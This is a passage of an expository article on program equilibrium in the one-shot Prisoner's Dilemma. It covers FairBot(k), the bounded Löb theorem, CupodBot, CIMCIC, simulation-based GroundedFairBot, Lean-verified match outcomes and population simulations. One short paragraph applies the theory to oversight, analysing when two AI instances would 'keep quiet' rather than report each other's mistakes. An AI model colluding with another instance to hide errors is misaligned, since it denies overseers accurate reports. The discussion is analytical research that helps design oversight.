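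The threshold k₂ is an ordinary number, because it comes from comparing the lengths of actual proofs and not just from a statement in S that such a number exists. FairBot(k) also checks strings of characters rather than working inside a model of arithmetic. These facts answer an objection by Stevens (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Version of Löb's Theorem*, that the threshold might be useless. Peano Arithmetic has non-standard models, which satisfy all its axioms but contain extra "numbers" larger than every ordinary one. If k₂ were one of those, a FairBot would have to search forever before it found the proof. A fairer complaint is that the theorem gives no figure for k₂, which depends on the details of the proof system.

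### FairBot(k) against itself

Let p[k] be "FairBot(k) cooperates with FairBot(k)", and let f(k) = k. If p[k] has a proof of at most k characters, FairBot(k) finds it and cooperates. S can prove this from the code for every k, which satisfies the theorem's first condition. The second condition holds because k grows faster than log k. So for all sufficiently large k, S proves that FairBot(k) cooperates with itself, and if S is sound, FairBot(k) does cooperate with itself.

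The proof is also much shorter than the budget. Like the proof of L[k], it has a part of fixed length and a part that grows with log k. Doubling the budget adds one binary digit to k, which lengthens the proof by only a few characters but lets the program search for proofs twice as long. Cooperation is therefore assured once k is large enough.

FairBot(k) is unexploitable for the same reason as the unlimited version, and two copies with a large enough budget are a program equilibrium.

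Most people who see this problem expect the opposite result. In several talks, Critch and colleagues had about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty discuss it in small groups for around five minutes and then predict the outcome. About 95% expected the search to run out and the program to defect. Critch had earlier reported that the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists he asked all either predicted defection or gave an invalid argument for cooperation. These polls were informal, and people who have just discussed a problem together don't answer independently, but the majority was large enough to leave little doubt that people intuitively expect defection.

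The usual mistake is to expect an infinite regress. On this mistaken view, proving that FairBot(k) cooperates requires proving that it finds a proof that it cooperates, which requires proving that it finds a proof that it finds a proof, and so on, so no finite proof could be enough. In another blog post, *osgt is weird*, Critch gives two hints that lead readers to this answer, then tells them it is wrong.

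It is wrong because it assumes that a proof about a search must reproduce the search. The actual proof uses only the fact that FairBot(k) will find a short enough proof if one exists, and it never describes the proof that FairBot(k) finds. The sentence L[k] refers to its own provability in a single finite line, so the proof never has to expand the self-reference.

Working upwards from smaller budgets, as some people do by treating the match like a repeated game, doesn't help, because FairBot(k) never checks how FairBot(k − 1) would play. The match also has only one possible outcome, although some people conclude that cooperation and defection are both possible because each looks consistent with itself. FairBot(k) is a deterministic program that halts, so it returns one definite answer, and whether a proof of at most k characters exists is a fixed fact.

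### Programs with different code and budgets

Even CliqueBot cooperates with copies of itself, but cooperating with a different program can be harder for FairBot(k). Suppose FairBot(1,000) plays FairBot(n), where n is a number with 5,000 random digits. Any proof about FairBot(n) has to work from its code, which contains n and is therefore longer than FairBot(1,000)'s whole budget. So FairBot(1,000) defects whether or not FairBot(n) would cooperate.

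Critch's remedy is to let the budget grow with the length of the opponent's code. If the code has ℓ characters, the program searches through proofs of up to k + G(ℓ) characters, where G is an increasing function. A program A(k) is *G-fair* if S proves that A(k) cooperates with any opponent of length ℓ whenever there is a proof of at most k + G(ℓ) characters that the opponent cooperates with A(k).

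Let A(m) and B(n) be two G-fair programs, which may have quite different code. In the 2016 version of the theorem, if G(ℓ) > 6 × f(2^ℓ), where f satisfies the growth condition of the bounded Löb theorem, then A(m) and B(n) cooperate whenever m and n both exceed some threshold. The 2^ℓ appears because a program of ℓ characters can contain a budget with up to about ℓ binary digits, which can be a number as large as 2^ℓ.

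How much extra searching this demands depends very heavily on f. For an opponent of a million characters, the condition gives these figures:

| f(k) | f(2^ℓ) | Extra budget when ℓ = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| log k × log log k | ℓ × log ℓ | about 120 million characters |
| (log k)² | ℓ² | 6 trillion characters |
| k | 2^ℓ | a number with more than 300,000 digits |

All three functions outgrow log k, so the theorem permits any of them when checking takes little work. With the slowest-growing function, the extra budget is about 120 times the length of the opponent. With f(k) = k, which was adequate for FairBot(k) against its copy, the extra budget is absurdly large. These amounts are sufficient, but smaller ones may also work.

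G-fairness does not constrain what a program does when it finds no proof. CooperateBot is G-fair because it always cooperates. FairBot is also G-fair if its budget includes the extra term, but it defects when its search fails. It therefore defects against some opponents that would have cooperated but whose code is too complicated for a short proof. Critch and colleagues think this could be a desirable property in a population of programs, because FairBots reward opponents whose cooperation is easy to verify, and also opponents that reward others for the same thing.

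### CupodBot: the same theorem makes programs defect

CupodBot(k) is FairBot(k) with C and D exchanged. It looks for a proof of defection, and cooperates if it doesn't find one:

```
def CupodBot_k(opponent_code):
    if S has a proof of at most k characters
       that "opponent(CupodBot_k) returns D":
        return D
    else:
        return C
```

This rule seems friendlier, because CupodBot cooperates by default and, if S is sound, never defects against an opponent that cooperates. According to Critch and colleagues, many readers expect CupodBots to cooperate more easily than FairBots.

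Let p[k] be the statement "CupodBot(k) defects against CupodBot(k)". If p[k] has a proof of at most k characters, the program finds it and defects. S can prove this implication for every k, so by the bounded Löb theorem p[k] is true for all sufficiently large k. Two such CupodBots therefore defect against each other and get 1 each, whereas two FairBots would get 2 each.

The payoffs don't affect the outcome here either. In both matches, the programs take whichever action requires a proof, whether or not it is the better one for them. FairBot needs a proof to cooperate, and CupodBot needs one to defect.

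A larger budget therefore has opposite effects on the two programs. Each pair below gives the first program's move, then the second's.

| Match | Tiny budget | Large budget |
|---|---|---|
| FairBot(k) against FairBot(k) | D, D | C, C |
| FairBot(k) against CooperateBot | D, C | C, C |
| CupodBot(k) against CupodBot(k) | C, C | D, D |
| CupodBot(k) against DefectBot | C, D | D, D |

CupodBot(10) cooperates with DefectBot because the proof that DefectBot defects is longer than 10 characters. A limit of a billion characters, or around 200,000 pages, is more than enough for that proof.

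Critch and colleagues argue that two human institutions may be cooperating only because neither understands the other well enough to predict that it will defect, and that they may start to defect if they show each other how they work. They suggest that institutions move from a policy like CupodBot's to one like FairBot's before doing so.

Overseers who want two instances to report each other's mistakes have the opposite preference, because cooperating means keeping quiet. If each instance kept quiet unless it proved that the other would report, then by the theorem both would report, given a large enough budget. If each reported unless it proved that the other would keep quiet, both would keep quiet.

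### Proving a conditional: CIMCIC

FairBot looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates. It could settle for less and look for a proof that its opponent cooperates *if it does so itself*. Critch and colleagues call this program CIMCIC, for "Cooperate If My Cooperation Implies Cooperation from the opponent":

```
def CIMCIC_k(opponent_code):
    if S has a proof of at most k characters that
       "if CIMCIC_k(opponent) returns C,
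        then opponent(CIMCIC_k) returns C":
        return C
    else:
        return D
```

CIMCIC is also unexploitable. It cooperates only if S has proved that its cooperation implies the opponent's, so whenever it cooperates, the opponent does too.

Two programs that implement CIMCIC(k) cooperate with each other when k is large enough, even if they are written differently and each cooperates only if that would make the other cooperate. Let A and B be the statements that the first and the second program cooperate. If S has a proof of A ∧ B with at most k/2 characters, a few more lines turn it into a proof of A → B, and a few more turn it into a proof of B → A. For large enough k, the extra lines fit in the remaining k/2 characters, so each program finds the proof it needs and cooperates. A proof of A ∧ B with at most k/2 characters would therefore make A ∧ B true. Since k/2 outgrows log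 k, the bounded Löb theorem implies that both programs cooperate. The same argument works for CIMCIC(k) against FairBot(k).

Critch and colleagues apply this argument to CIMCIC(k) against an exact copy, although it is not needed there. The two halves of the conditional are the same statement, and "if p, then p" has a trivial proof.

The conditional can also be easy to prove against a quite different program. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* considers an opponent that cooperates with a small probability and otherwise simulates the other player and copies its move. The opponent's code directly implies that it cooperates if CIMCIC does, so CIMCIC cooperates with it without needing Löb's theorem. FairBot also cooperates with it, but the proof requires the theorem. These results assume unlimited proof search.

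Programs that search for proofs of conditionals can also be misjudged. Critch and colleagues define DIMCID, which defects if it proves that its own cooperation would imply its opponent's defection, and otherwise cooperates. They include DIMCID against CooperateBot as an exercise marked easy, and answer that both cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues refute this answer with Löb's theorem.

In logic, a conditional is true whenever its first half is false. A short proof that DIMCID(k) defects against CooperateBot could therefore be extended by a few lines to prove "if DIMCID(k) cooperates, CooperateBot defects". DIMCID(k) would find that proof and defect. The statement that it defects is thus self-fulfilling, so with a large enough budget it defects, and CooperateBot gets 0. The same argument works for any fixed opponent, so DIMCID(k), which was meant to defect only in self-defence, defects against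 all of them once k is large enough.

CIMCIC avoids this problem. If there were a short proof that CIMCIC defects, its conditional would also be trivially provable, so it would cooperate. The short proof would then have a false conclusion, which is impossible in a sound system.

### Programs that act at random

Critch and colleagues also describe a FairBot that acts partly at random. It has a budget k and a probability q, and it searches for a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q. If it finds one, it cooperates with probability q. Otherwise it defects.

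Let p[k] be the statement that this program cooperates with its copy with probability at least q. If p[k] has a proof within the budget, the program cooperates with probability q, which makes p[k] true. The bounded Löb theorem then applies as before. For large k, each program fails to cooperate with probability at most 1 − q. The probability that at least one fails is at most 2(1 − q), so both cooperate with probability at least 1 − 2(1 − q) = 2q − 1.

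If q is 0.9, both cooperate at least 80% of the time. If their random choices are independent, the figure is q², or 81%. The general bound is zero at q = 0.5, but the probability of mutual cooperation approaches 1 as q does.

Critch and colleagues present this as evidence that their results don't depend on the rigidity of logic. It supports their claim only partly, because only the moves are uncertain. Each program still reads the other's exact code and needs a strict proof, though now about a probability. The theorem doesn't cover a program that judges, without a proof, that its opponent will probably cooperate.

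## Where the theorems give no answer or no practical method

FairBot(k) always halts, but it can take too long to be practical. It tries every string of up to k characters in alphabetical order, and the number of strings grows exponentially with k. Even a two-symbol alphabet gives about 2.5 × 10³⁰ strings of at most 100 characters, and a computer that checked a billion of them a second would need about 80 trillion years. A proof about FairBot would require longer strings still, because 100 binary digits are hardly enough to write down its code.

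The bounded Löb theorem also doesn't help anyone choose k, since it guarantees cooperation above a threshold without giving the threshold's value. Critch and colleagues left open the problem of extending the theorem to track the proof lengths needed in each match. Duclaux and colleagues proved that thresholds exist but did not compute them, and one of their results suggests that a computed value might be too large to be useful. They showed that verifying a proof of n characters inside their proof system takes at most about n¹⁶ characters. If it took that many, the argument behind the theorem would need k to be larger than (log k)¹⁶. Even ignoring constants, k stays above (log k)¹⁶ only once it exceeds about 3 × 10³² characters. The bound of n¹⁶ is probably very loose, so the true threshold may be far lower.

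### Simulating the opponent instead

Caspar Oesterheld proposed a program that needs no proofs in *Robust program equilibrium* (2018). He calls it the ε-grounded FairBot, where ε is a small probability such as 0.01:

```
def GroundedFairBot(opponent_code):
    if random() < epsilon:
        return C
    else:
        return opponent(GroundedFairBot)
```

Two programs that always simulated each other would never stop. When two GroundedFairBots meet, each call returns C at once with probability ε and otherwise simulates the other program. The first call to return C at once ends the chain of simulations, and all the earlier calls copy the C. Both programs therefore always cooperate, after (1 − ε)/ε simulations on average, which is 99 when ε is 0.01.

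Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's previous move. GroundedFairBot's random C plays the role of that initial cooperation. It also makes the program slightly exploitable, because it cooperates with DefectBot 1% of the time. With the payoffs used so far, DefectBot earns 1.02 on average, less than the 2 it would earn by cooperating. Two GroundedFairBots are a program equilibrium with these payoffs as long as ε is at most one half.

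Simulation is attractive mainly because it works on programs that nobody understands. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* points out that if the opponent is a large neural network, it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about its output, but one can still run it. Oesterheld raises the same doubt about proofs in an interview with Filan (2026), *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*. Filan replies that the proofs model agents with good beliefs about each other, and that one hopes something like Löb's theorem holds for such beliefs, though he doesn't know whether it does.

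Filan thinks it is wasteful that halving ε roughly doubles the average number of simulations without changing the result. Oesterheld agrees, and suggests that a program could analyse both codes before running anything. It might detect that every call in the chain just passes on a C, and return C immediately. Filan observes that this amounts to checking for a few specific kinds of proof.

With three players, GroundedFairBot may never finish. Each call that doesn't return C immediately simulates two opponents, so each simulation starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average. When ε is 0.01, the expected number of new simulations nearly doubles at each step. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer fix this by having each program choose the depth of its simulations in advance, using random numbers shared by all the programs, and pass smaller depths to the programs it simulates. The modified programs halt with probability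 1, but *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* notes that their expected running time is infinite by default for small ε. The proof-based argument has no comparable problem with a third FairBot.

### Trying the right proof first

Oesterheld had argued that simulation takes less computation than searching for proofs. Critch and colleagues reply that the exponential running time comes from searching in alphabetical order, and the proof of the bounded theorem doesn't depend on the order. If the program's list of strings begins with the proof that FairBot(k) cooperates with itself, both copies find it and cooperate within a fraction of a second.

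This is correct, but someone has to find the proof beforehand and put it on the list. The proof also depends on the code of both programs, so whoever writes it needs a good idea of which opponent the program will face. Critch and colleagues acknowledge a trade-off between speed and how much the two implementations may differ. The reordering also saves no time when there is no proof to find. Against DefectBot, for example, FairBot(k) still goes through every string before it defects.

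Giving up the search earlier would save time but weaken the guarantee of cooperation. The bounded theorem applies only if the proof system S can prove that FairBot(k) cooperates whenever there is a short enough proof that its opponent cooperates. A search that follows promising leads and skips the rest might miss such a proof, so a program that relied only on that kind of search would need a new argument to show that it cooperates.

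Critch and colleagues turned the question into a challenge to write FairBot(k) in a proof assistant such as HOL or Coq, give it a heuristic search, and see whether two copies halt in mutual cooperation on an ordinary retail computer. They conjectured that it can be done. Four years later, Duclaux and colleagues did not attempt it. They describe the search as "computationally impractical" and, instead of running FairBot(k), prove what it would do. AI agents wrote most of their proofs, so automated systems can evidently handle arguments of this kind. But the challenge requires a program that finds the proof about itself in its own proof system and then acts on it.

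### FairBot(k) against CupodBot(k)

Some matches are hard to predict even with unlimited computing power. One is FairBot(k) against CupodBot(k), which cooperates unless it proves that its opponent defects. The bounded theorem settles matches in which each program takes an action if it proves that the other will take the same action. It doesn't settle this match, because FairBot needs a proof that CupodBot cooperates, and CupodBot cooperates only if it fails to find a proof that FairBot defects.

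If both could search without limit, the outcome would be easy to work out, because PA can't prove that any statement lacks a proof. It therefore can't prove that CupodBot cooperates, so FairBot defects. It also can't prove that FairBot defects, so CupodBot cooperates. The outcome is (D, C), which gives FairBot 3 and CupodBot 0.

This reasoning fails for limited searches because a consistent system *can* prove that a statement has no short proof, by checking every short string. FairBot(k) might conceivably find a quicker way to prove that CupodBot(k) will find no proof. Critch and colleagues conjectured in 2022 that the outcome is still (D, C), but they couldn't prove it.

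A symmetry argument suggests, but does not prove, that FairBot(k) defects against CupodBot(k) while CupodBot(k) cooperates. Exchanging C and D everywhere turns each program into the other, so the match stays the same except that the players swap places. The two programs would therefore have to make opposite moves. Since FairBot never cooperates with a defector, it would have to be the one that defects.

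Critch and colleagues saw that this argument fails because the exchange affects the letters in the two programs but not those inside the proof checker. A proof system might represent C by 0 and D by 1, for example, and the axioms of arithmetic don't treat 0 and 1 alike. A fact about C might then have a proof of k characters while the shortest proof of the mirrored fact about D has k + 1, so one program's search would succeed and the other's would fail.

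Duclaux and colleagues repaired the argument by building a proof system that is symmetric in the two actions. They added two symbols, c_C and c_D, to Peano Arithmetic, with an axiom that one of them is 0 and the other is 1, without specifying which. They included this axiom in both orders, so that exchanging the symbols turns every axiom into an axiom, and they counted every symbol in a proof as one character. Exchanging c_C and c_D throughout a valid proof therefore gives a valid proof of the same length.

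They also had to change how proofs refer to programs. Arithmetic normally encodes a program as a number, and FairBot's number stays the same when c_C and c_D are swapped. Duclaux and colleagues instead name a program by a number it shares with its mirror image, plus an instruction for filling in the actions. The instruction lists c_C and c_D in one order for FairBot and in the opposite order for CupodBot, so swapping the symbols turns one program's name into the other's.

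The rest of the argument is short:

1. FairBot(k) searches for a proof that CupodBot(k) cooperates with it.
2. CupodBot(k) searches for a proof that FairBot(k) defects against it. This is the same statement with the actions exchanged.
3. A proof of either statement yields an equally long proof of the other, so both searches succeed or both fail.
4. If both succeeded, FairBot(k) would cooperate with a defector, which is impossible because the system is sound.
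5. Both searches therefore fail, so FairBot(k) defects and CupodBot(k) cooperates.

Unlike the results that use the bounded Löb theorem, this one holds for every k, however small. It requires equal budgets, because the mirror image of FairBot(k) is CupodBot(k), not CupodBot(k + 1). It also applies only to the symmetric proof system. It would be surprising if the outcome depended on that symmetry, but the proof doesn't rule it out.

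### Proving that a search fails

Symmetry determines the outcome of this match, but not how hard it is to prove that a search fails. A system can always prove such a failure by listing every string of up to k characters and rejecting each one, but that proof is astronomically longer than k characters. One might hope for a proof that fits within k.

Duclaux and colleagues show that there isn't always one. Their example, AntiBot(k), plays against itself and does the opposite of what it proves:

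```
def AntiBot_k(opponent_code):
    if S has a proof of at most k characters
       that "AntiBot_k(AntiBot_k) returns D":
        return C
    else:
        return D
```

AntiBot(k) searches for a proof in S, at most k characters long, that AntiBot(k) defects, and it cooperates if it finds one. If it found one, S would have proved something false. S is sound, so the search fails and AntiBot(k) defects. S cannot prove this defection within k characters, because the search would have found the proof. This shows that when a search with budget k fails, S cannot always prove within k characters what the program does as a result. Proving that a search fails can therefore take more characters than the search covers, and nobody knows in general how many more.

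Another of their programs, CupodTrollBot(k), shows why this matters for cooperation. It searches for a proof that its opponent is literally CupodBot(k), defects if it finds one, and otherwise cooperates. It always cooperates against FairBot(k), because FairBot(k) is not CupodBot(k) and a sound system can't prove that it is. A person sees this immediately, but FairBot(k) has to prove it within k characters. S easily proves that FairBot(k) and CupodBot(k) are different. To conclude that CupodTrollBot(k)'s search fails, S must also prove that it has no short proof that they are the same, which in effect means proving that its short proofs don't contradict each other.

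Let Con(n) be the statement that no proof in S of at most n characters ends in a contradiction. S can't prove its own consistency, but it can prove Con(n) for each particular n, because there are only finitely many strings to check. Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that the length of the shortest proof of Con(n) is at least n raised to some fixed positive power. To the knowledge of Duclaux and colleagues, it is an open question whether Con(n) has a proof of about n characters. They call this the bounded consistency problem.

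They proved that if FairBot(k) finds the proof it needs against CupodTrollBot(k), then S can prove Con(n), for an n just below k, in slightly more than k characters. So a proof that the two programs cooperate would also solve the bounded consistency problem. If FairBot(k) doesn't find the proof it needs, it defects and the outcome is (D, C). The result is odd because FairBot(k) can prove that a copy of itself will cooperate, but perhaps not that a program which cooperates with nearly everyone will.

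PrudentBot faces the same obstacle when it tests how FairBot treats DefectBot, which is why the original runs that test in PA+1. Duclaux and colleagues define a limited version, PrudentBot(k), which runs both tests in S with a budget of k. If no proof of failure fits within the budget, PrudentBot(k) defects against all 14 programs they consider, including FairBot(k) and itself. If the proofs fit, it cooperates with FairBot(k) and itself.

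They comment that when proof searches have budgets, there is no stronger system to use, only a larger budget. That seems too pessimistic. A budget-limited PrudentBot could run its second test in S plus the axiom that S is consistent. A single argument would then show, for every k, that FairBot(k) finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates, and the original reasoning should still apply.

### What Lean checked

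Arguments of this kind are easy to get wrong, which is one reason Duclaux and colleagues had Lean check theirs. They designed the definitions and theorem statements themselves, and AI agents wrote most of the code, which contains about 11,000 theorems and lemmas. Lean's kernel, the small core program that checks each proof, accepts all of them with no axioms beyond Lean's standard three. A sceptic still has to judge ten definitions, including those of proof length and of a program playing an action.

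About 96,000 of the 159,000 lines prove only that S can verify its own proofs with limited resources. Critch and colleagues assumed a stronger version of this without proof.

The main result is a table of 78 matches among twelve programs, including each program against itself. Lean confirms the outcome of 69 matches. For the other nine, it confirms theorems that give the possible outcomes and the condition they depend on. All nine involve either FairBot or CIMCIC, which cooperates if it proves that its own cooperation implies its opponent's.

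One of the nine is FairBot(k) against DBot, which simulates its opponent against DefectBot and then does the opposite of what the opponent did. FairBot(k) defects against DefectBot, so DBot cooperates with FairBot(k). To prove that DBot cooperates, FairBot(k) would have to prove that its own search against DefectBot fails.

The table below lists answers to four of the questions that Critch and colleagues left open in 2022, for the symmetric proof system and equal budgets.

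| Question | Answer from Duclaux and colleagues |
|---|---|
| FairBot(k) against CupodBot(k) | (D, C) for every k |
| FairBot(k) against DIMCID(k) | (D, D) for large k |
| CupodBot(k) against CIMCIC(k) | Still open: (C, C), (C, D) or (D, D), depending on which proofs fit within k |
| Is there a limited PrudentBot? | Yes, but whether it cooperates with anyone depends on which proofs fit within k |

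The answer for DIMCID follows from the refutation of the 2022 example in which it cooperates with CooperateBot. DIMCID(k) defects against everyone for large k, so FairBot(k) can't prove that DIMCID(k) cooperates, and therefore FairBot(k) defects too.

### Whether different kinds of program cooperate

FairBot, CIMCIC, PrudentBot and GroundedFairBot all cooperate with copies of themselves. They would be less useful if, like CliqueBot, each cooperated only with copies of itself. Oesterheld's *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* shows that, with one adjustment to PrudentBot, any two of the four cooperate with each other. Since cooperating is the best response to each of them, every such pair is a program equilibrium. CliqueBot and each of the four defect against each other.

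The proof for FairBot and GroundedFairBot shows how a program that searches for proofs can work with one that doesn't. Let F be "FairBot cooperates" and G be "GroundedFairBot cooperates". PA proves each of these lines:

1. □G → F, from FairBot's code.
2. F → G, because GroundedFairBot either cooperates at random or copies FairBot's move.
3. □G → G, from lines 1 and 2.
4. G, from line 3 by Löb's theorem.

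FairBot finds the proof of G and cooperates. GroundedFairBot copies FairBot, so it also cooperates, without acting on a proof itself.

PrudentBot needs the adjustment because its original test requires the opponent to defect against DefectBot with certainty, and GroundedFairBot does so only with probability 1 − ε. PrudentBot would therefore defect, and GroundedFairBot would defect too, except when it cooperated at random. Oesterheld relaxes the test to require only a probability of at least θ. The two programs then cooperate if θ is at most 1 − ε. With θ = 0.95, for example, PrudentBot cooperates with a GroundedFairBot whose ε is 0.01 but not with one whose ε is 0.1.

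Oesterheld mostly ignores limits on proof length, and not all of his results are known to hold under such limits. Critch and colleagues had already proved that FairBot(k) and CIMCIC(k) cooperate for large k. FairBot(k) and GroundedFairBot should as well, since the bounded theorem can replace Löb's theorem on line 4. But whether PrudentBot(k) cooperates with FairBot(k) or CIMCIC(k), as Duclaux and colleagues define these programs, depends on whether a proof of a failed search fits within k characters.

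Mixing the two methods also loses simulation's speed advantage, because GroundedFairBot has to run FairBot(k), including its entire proof search, to copy FairBot(k)'s move.

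## Computer experiments on how much programs must know about each other

In 2013 members of LessWrong, a web forum, held a Prisoner's Dilemma tournament for programs that could read each other's code. Each entrant submitted one function in the programming language Scheme, which played a single round against each of the others and had ten seconds to return C or D. If a program crashed or ran out of time, it got the score for cooperating and its opponent got the score for facing a defector, so a program never scored higher by crashing than by defecting.

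Reading the opponent's code did not seem to help. According to the organiser's report, *Prisoner’s dilemma tournament results* (Mennen, 2013), the top three of the 21 entries ignored their opponent's code and moved at random. They scored 39, 38 and 36 points, and the winner was biased towards defecting. In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, Glass (2026) takes this as a sign that attempts to analyse other people's programs had failed badly.

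One run of the tournament was too noisy to show that. Three programs that always cooperate scored 24, 26 and 28, a wider spread than the gap between first and third place. In the discussion under Mennen's report, a participant gave average scores from another 100 runs. The original winner dropped to third with 34.95 points, behind Quinn (37.08) and selbram (36.15), whose programs did examine their opponents.

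Those two programs did well mostly by defecting, though. Quinn's cooperated with the three CooperateBots and defected against every other program. Selbram's was supposed to cooperate with opponents that simulated it properly, but in the original run it never cooperated. It therefore behaved like DefectBot, and it came within a point of the top score.

The tournament was a poor test of Löbian cooperation, partly because the field was hard to analyse. Nearly a fifth of the programs moved at random, so a simulation of one can return C even if the program then plays D. The entry loosely modelled on PrudentBot had a bug that made it crash whenever it simulated an opponent that ran code of its own.

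### Eight programs in one population

Duclaux and colleagues put three of the tournament's entries (DBot, OBot and EBot) into a set of eight programs and asked which of the eight would prosper. They calculated the answer from the outcomes they had already proved for each pair, which hold when the proof budget k is large.

A player gets 3 for defecting against a cooperator, 2 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection and −1 for cooperating with a defector. The last column gives each program's score against FairBot(k).

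| Program | Cooperates if | Earns against FairBot(k) |
|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | always | 2 |
| DefectBot | never | 0 |
| TitForTatBot | the opponent cooperates with CooperateBot | 2 |
| DBot | the opponent defects against DefectBot | −1 |
| OBot | the opponent cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot | 0 |
| EBot | the opponent defects against DefectBot, and cooperates with CooperateBot or with a program that copies its move | −1 |
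| FairBot(k) | it proves that the opponent cooperates with it | 2 |
| CupodBot(k) | it finds no proof that the opponent defects against it | −1 |

The entries for DBot and EBot assume that FairBot(k) can't fit the proof it needs into its budget. If it can, both pairs cooperate.

Players may choose a program at random, with whatever probabilities they like. Duclaux and colleagues listed all the equilibria of this larger game and found 21 extreme ones, from which all the others can be made by mixing. They fall into three groups:

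- **Full cooperation (16 extreme equilibria).** Both players use only CooperateBot, TitForTatBot and FairBot(k), and each earns 2.
- **Partial cooperation (1).** Each player picks CooperateBot with probability 1/2, OBot with 1/3 and EBot with 1/6. They cooperate with each other 11 times in 18, and each earns 1.5 on average.
- **Full defection (4).** Both players use DefectBot, sometimes mixed with OBot, and earn 0.

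In every fully cooperative equilibrium, both players choose FairBot(k) with probability at least 1/9. No other program appears in all of them. This minimum is needed to make switching to DefectBot or OBot unprofitable. Suppose a player uses CooperateBot with probability c and TitForTatBot with probability t. An opponent who switches to DefectBot gets 3 from CooperateBot and nothing from TitForTatBot or FairBot(k), so 3c must be at most 2. An opponent who switches to OBot gets 2 from CooperateBot, 3 from TitForTatBot and nothing from FairBot(k), so 2c + 3t must also be at most 2. Under these limits, c + t is largest when c is 2/3 and t is 2/9, which leaves 1/9 for FairBot(k).

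### Which equilibrium a population reaches

Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, so it matters which equilibrium the players reach. Duclaux and colleagues studied this with replicator dynamics, a standard model of evolution in games. Programs in a large population meet at random, and each program's share of the population grows at a rate equal to its average payoff minus the population's average payoff.

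For example, suppose half the population is CooperateBot and half is DefectBot. CooperateBot earns 0.5 on average and DefectBot earns 1.5, so DefectBot spreads. If FairBot(k) replaces CooperateBot, it earns 1 on average, from meeting its own copies, while DefectBot earns 0 and declines.

Duclaux and colleagues drew 1,000 starting populations at random from all possible mixtures of the eight programs, and every one reached full cooperation. In 955 of them, CooperateBot, TitForTatBot and FairBot(k) all survived. These three always cooperate with each other, so once the rest are gone they earn the same and their shares stop changing. They differ in how well they resist newcomers. DefectBot can invade a population of CooperateBots, and OBot can invade a population of TitForTatBots, but none of the other seven programs earns more against FairBot(k) than FairBot(k) earns against itself.

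A random starting population contains some FairBots, an eighth of the total on average, and replicator dynamics can't create a program that is missing. The simulations therefore show that FairBot(k) spreads once it is present, but not how it would arise.

Two of the checks gave slightly less cooperation. In the first, Duclaux and colleagues added CupodTrollBot(k) and a second "troll", which defects only if it proves that its opponent is FairBot(k). 97.5% of the populations reached full cooperation, and most of the others were still defecting when the simulation ended. DefectBot earns 3 against the second troll, which cooperates with it, while FairBot(k) earns 0. By the time the trolls have died out, FairBot(k) may be so rare that it almost never meets a copy of itself and recovers extremely slowly.

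When Duclaux and colleagues also added CIMCIC and its mirror image, all the populations cooperated again. CIMCIC makes the same moves as FairBot(k) against all eight original programs, but the second troll doesn't recognise it.

The second check used the original eight programs again and assumed that FairBot(k) *can* fit the two doubtful proofs into its budget. Two more partly cooperative equilibria appeared, and 95.9% of the populations reached full cooperation. The rest were still defecting at the end. So FairBot(k) did slightly worse when it could prove more about its opponents.

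### A blurred view of the opponent

Up to this point, every program knew exactly which program it faced. Duclaux and colleagues then gave each program only a belief, a probability for each of the eight programs its opponent might be. The program applies its usual rule to each of the eight and adds up the probabilities of those with which it would cooperate. It cooperates if the total is at least α, a number between 0 and 1 that the researchers call the caution parameter.

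The belief puts most weight on programs that resemble the actual opponent. Duclaux and colleagues measured resemblance in two ways. The behavioural signal counts how many of the eight possible opponents two programs treat differently. The syntactic signal counts the edits needed to turn one program's code structure into the other's, relative to the size of the larger program. In both cases, a program at distance d from the actual opponent gets a weight proportional to exp(−d/T), so a larger T spreads the weight more evenly across programs.

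Suppose two FairBots meet and receive behavioural signals with T = 1. Each then assigns a probability of 67% to its opponent being FairBot(k), 9% each to TitForTatBot, OBot and CupodBot(k), 3% to DefectBot, and the remaining 2% to the other three combined. FairBot(k) would cooperate with FairBot(k), TitForTatBot and CooperateBot, whose probabilities total about 77%. So the two FairBots cooperate if their caution is 0.7 and defect if it is 0.8.

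FairBot(k) can be exploited in this setting because its proofs, though still correct, may be about programs other than its opponent.

To compare the two signals, Duclaux and colleagues defined the transparency level as the fraction of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a signal removes on average. The level ranges from 0, where the signal gives no information about the opponent's identity, to 1, where it identifies the opponent exactly. With eight equally likely programs, the uncertainty is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. A signal with a level of 0.48 removes 1.44 bits and leaves 1.56, about as much as with three equally likely programs.

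They then varied the transparency level in steps of 0.01. The table gives the lowest level at which a fully cooperative equilibrium exists.

| Caution | Behavioural signal | Syntactic signal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Outcomes change abruptly at each threshold. With behavioural signals and a caution of 0.8, every equilibrium is mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium appears, and every simulated population reaches it. Below the thresholds, populations end in mutual defection except in a few narrow ranges of the behavioural signal, where they cycle among four programs and cooperate about a fifth of the time.

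The last row of the table follows from how the signals work. Unless the view is perfectly sharp, every program gets some probability, including DefectBot. A FairBot with a caution of 1 cooperates only if it is willing to cooperate with every program on the list, so any blur makes it defect.

The single threshold also depends on the assumption about FairBot's two doubtful proofs. If the proofs do fit, high transparency still leads to full cooperation. But at the higher caution levels, cooperative equilibria also appear in some ranges of low transparency and disappear just above them, so more transparency doesn't always mean more cooperation. Duclaux and colleagues do not claim a threshold for the case where the proofs fit.

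### Changes that the opponent cannot see

In all these games, the risk that the opponent will notice and defect too discourages a player from switching to a defecting program. *Translucent Players* (2016) describes people's behaviour similarly. Players who consider defecting believe there is some probability p that the other player will detect it and defect too. With the payoffs above, a player who expects cooperation gets 2 by cooperating and 3(1 − p) on average by defecting, so cooperating is at least as good if p is 1/3 or more.

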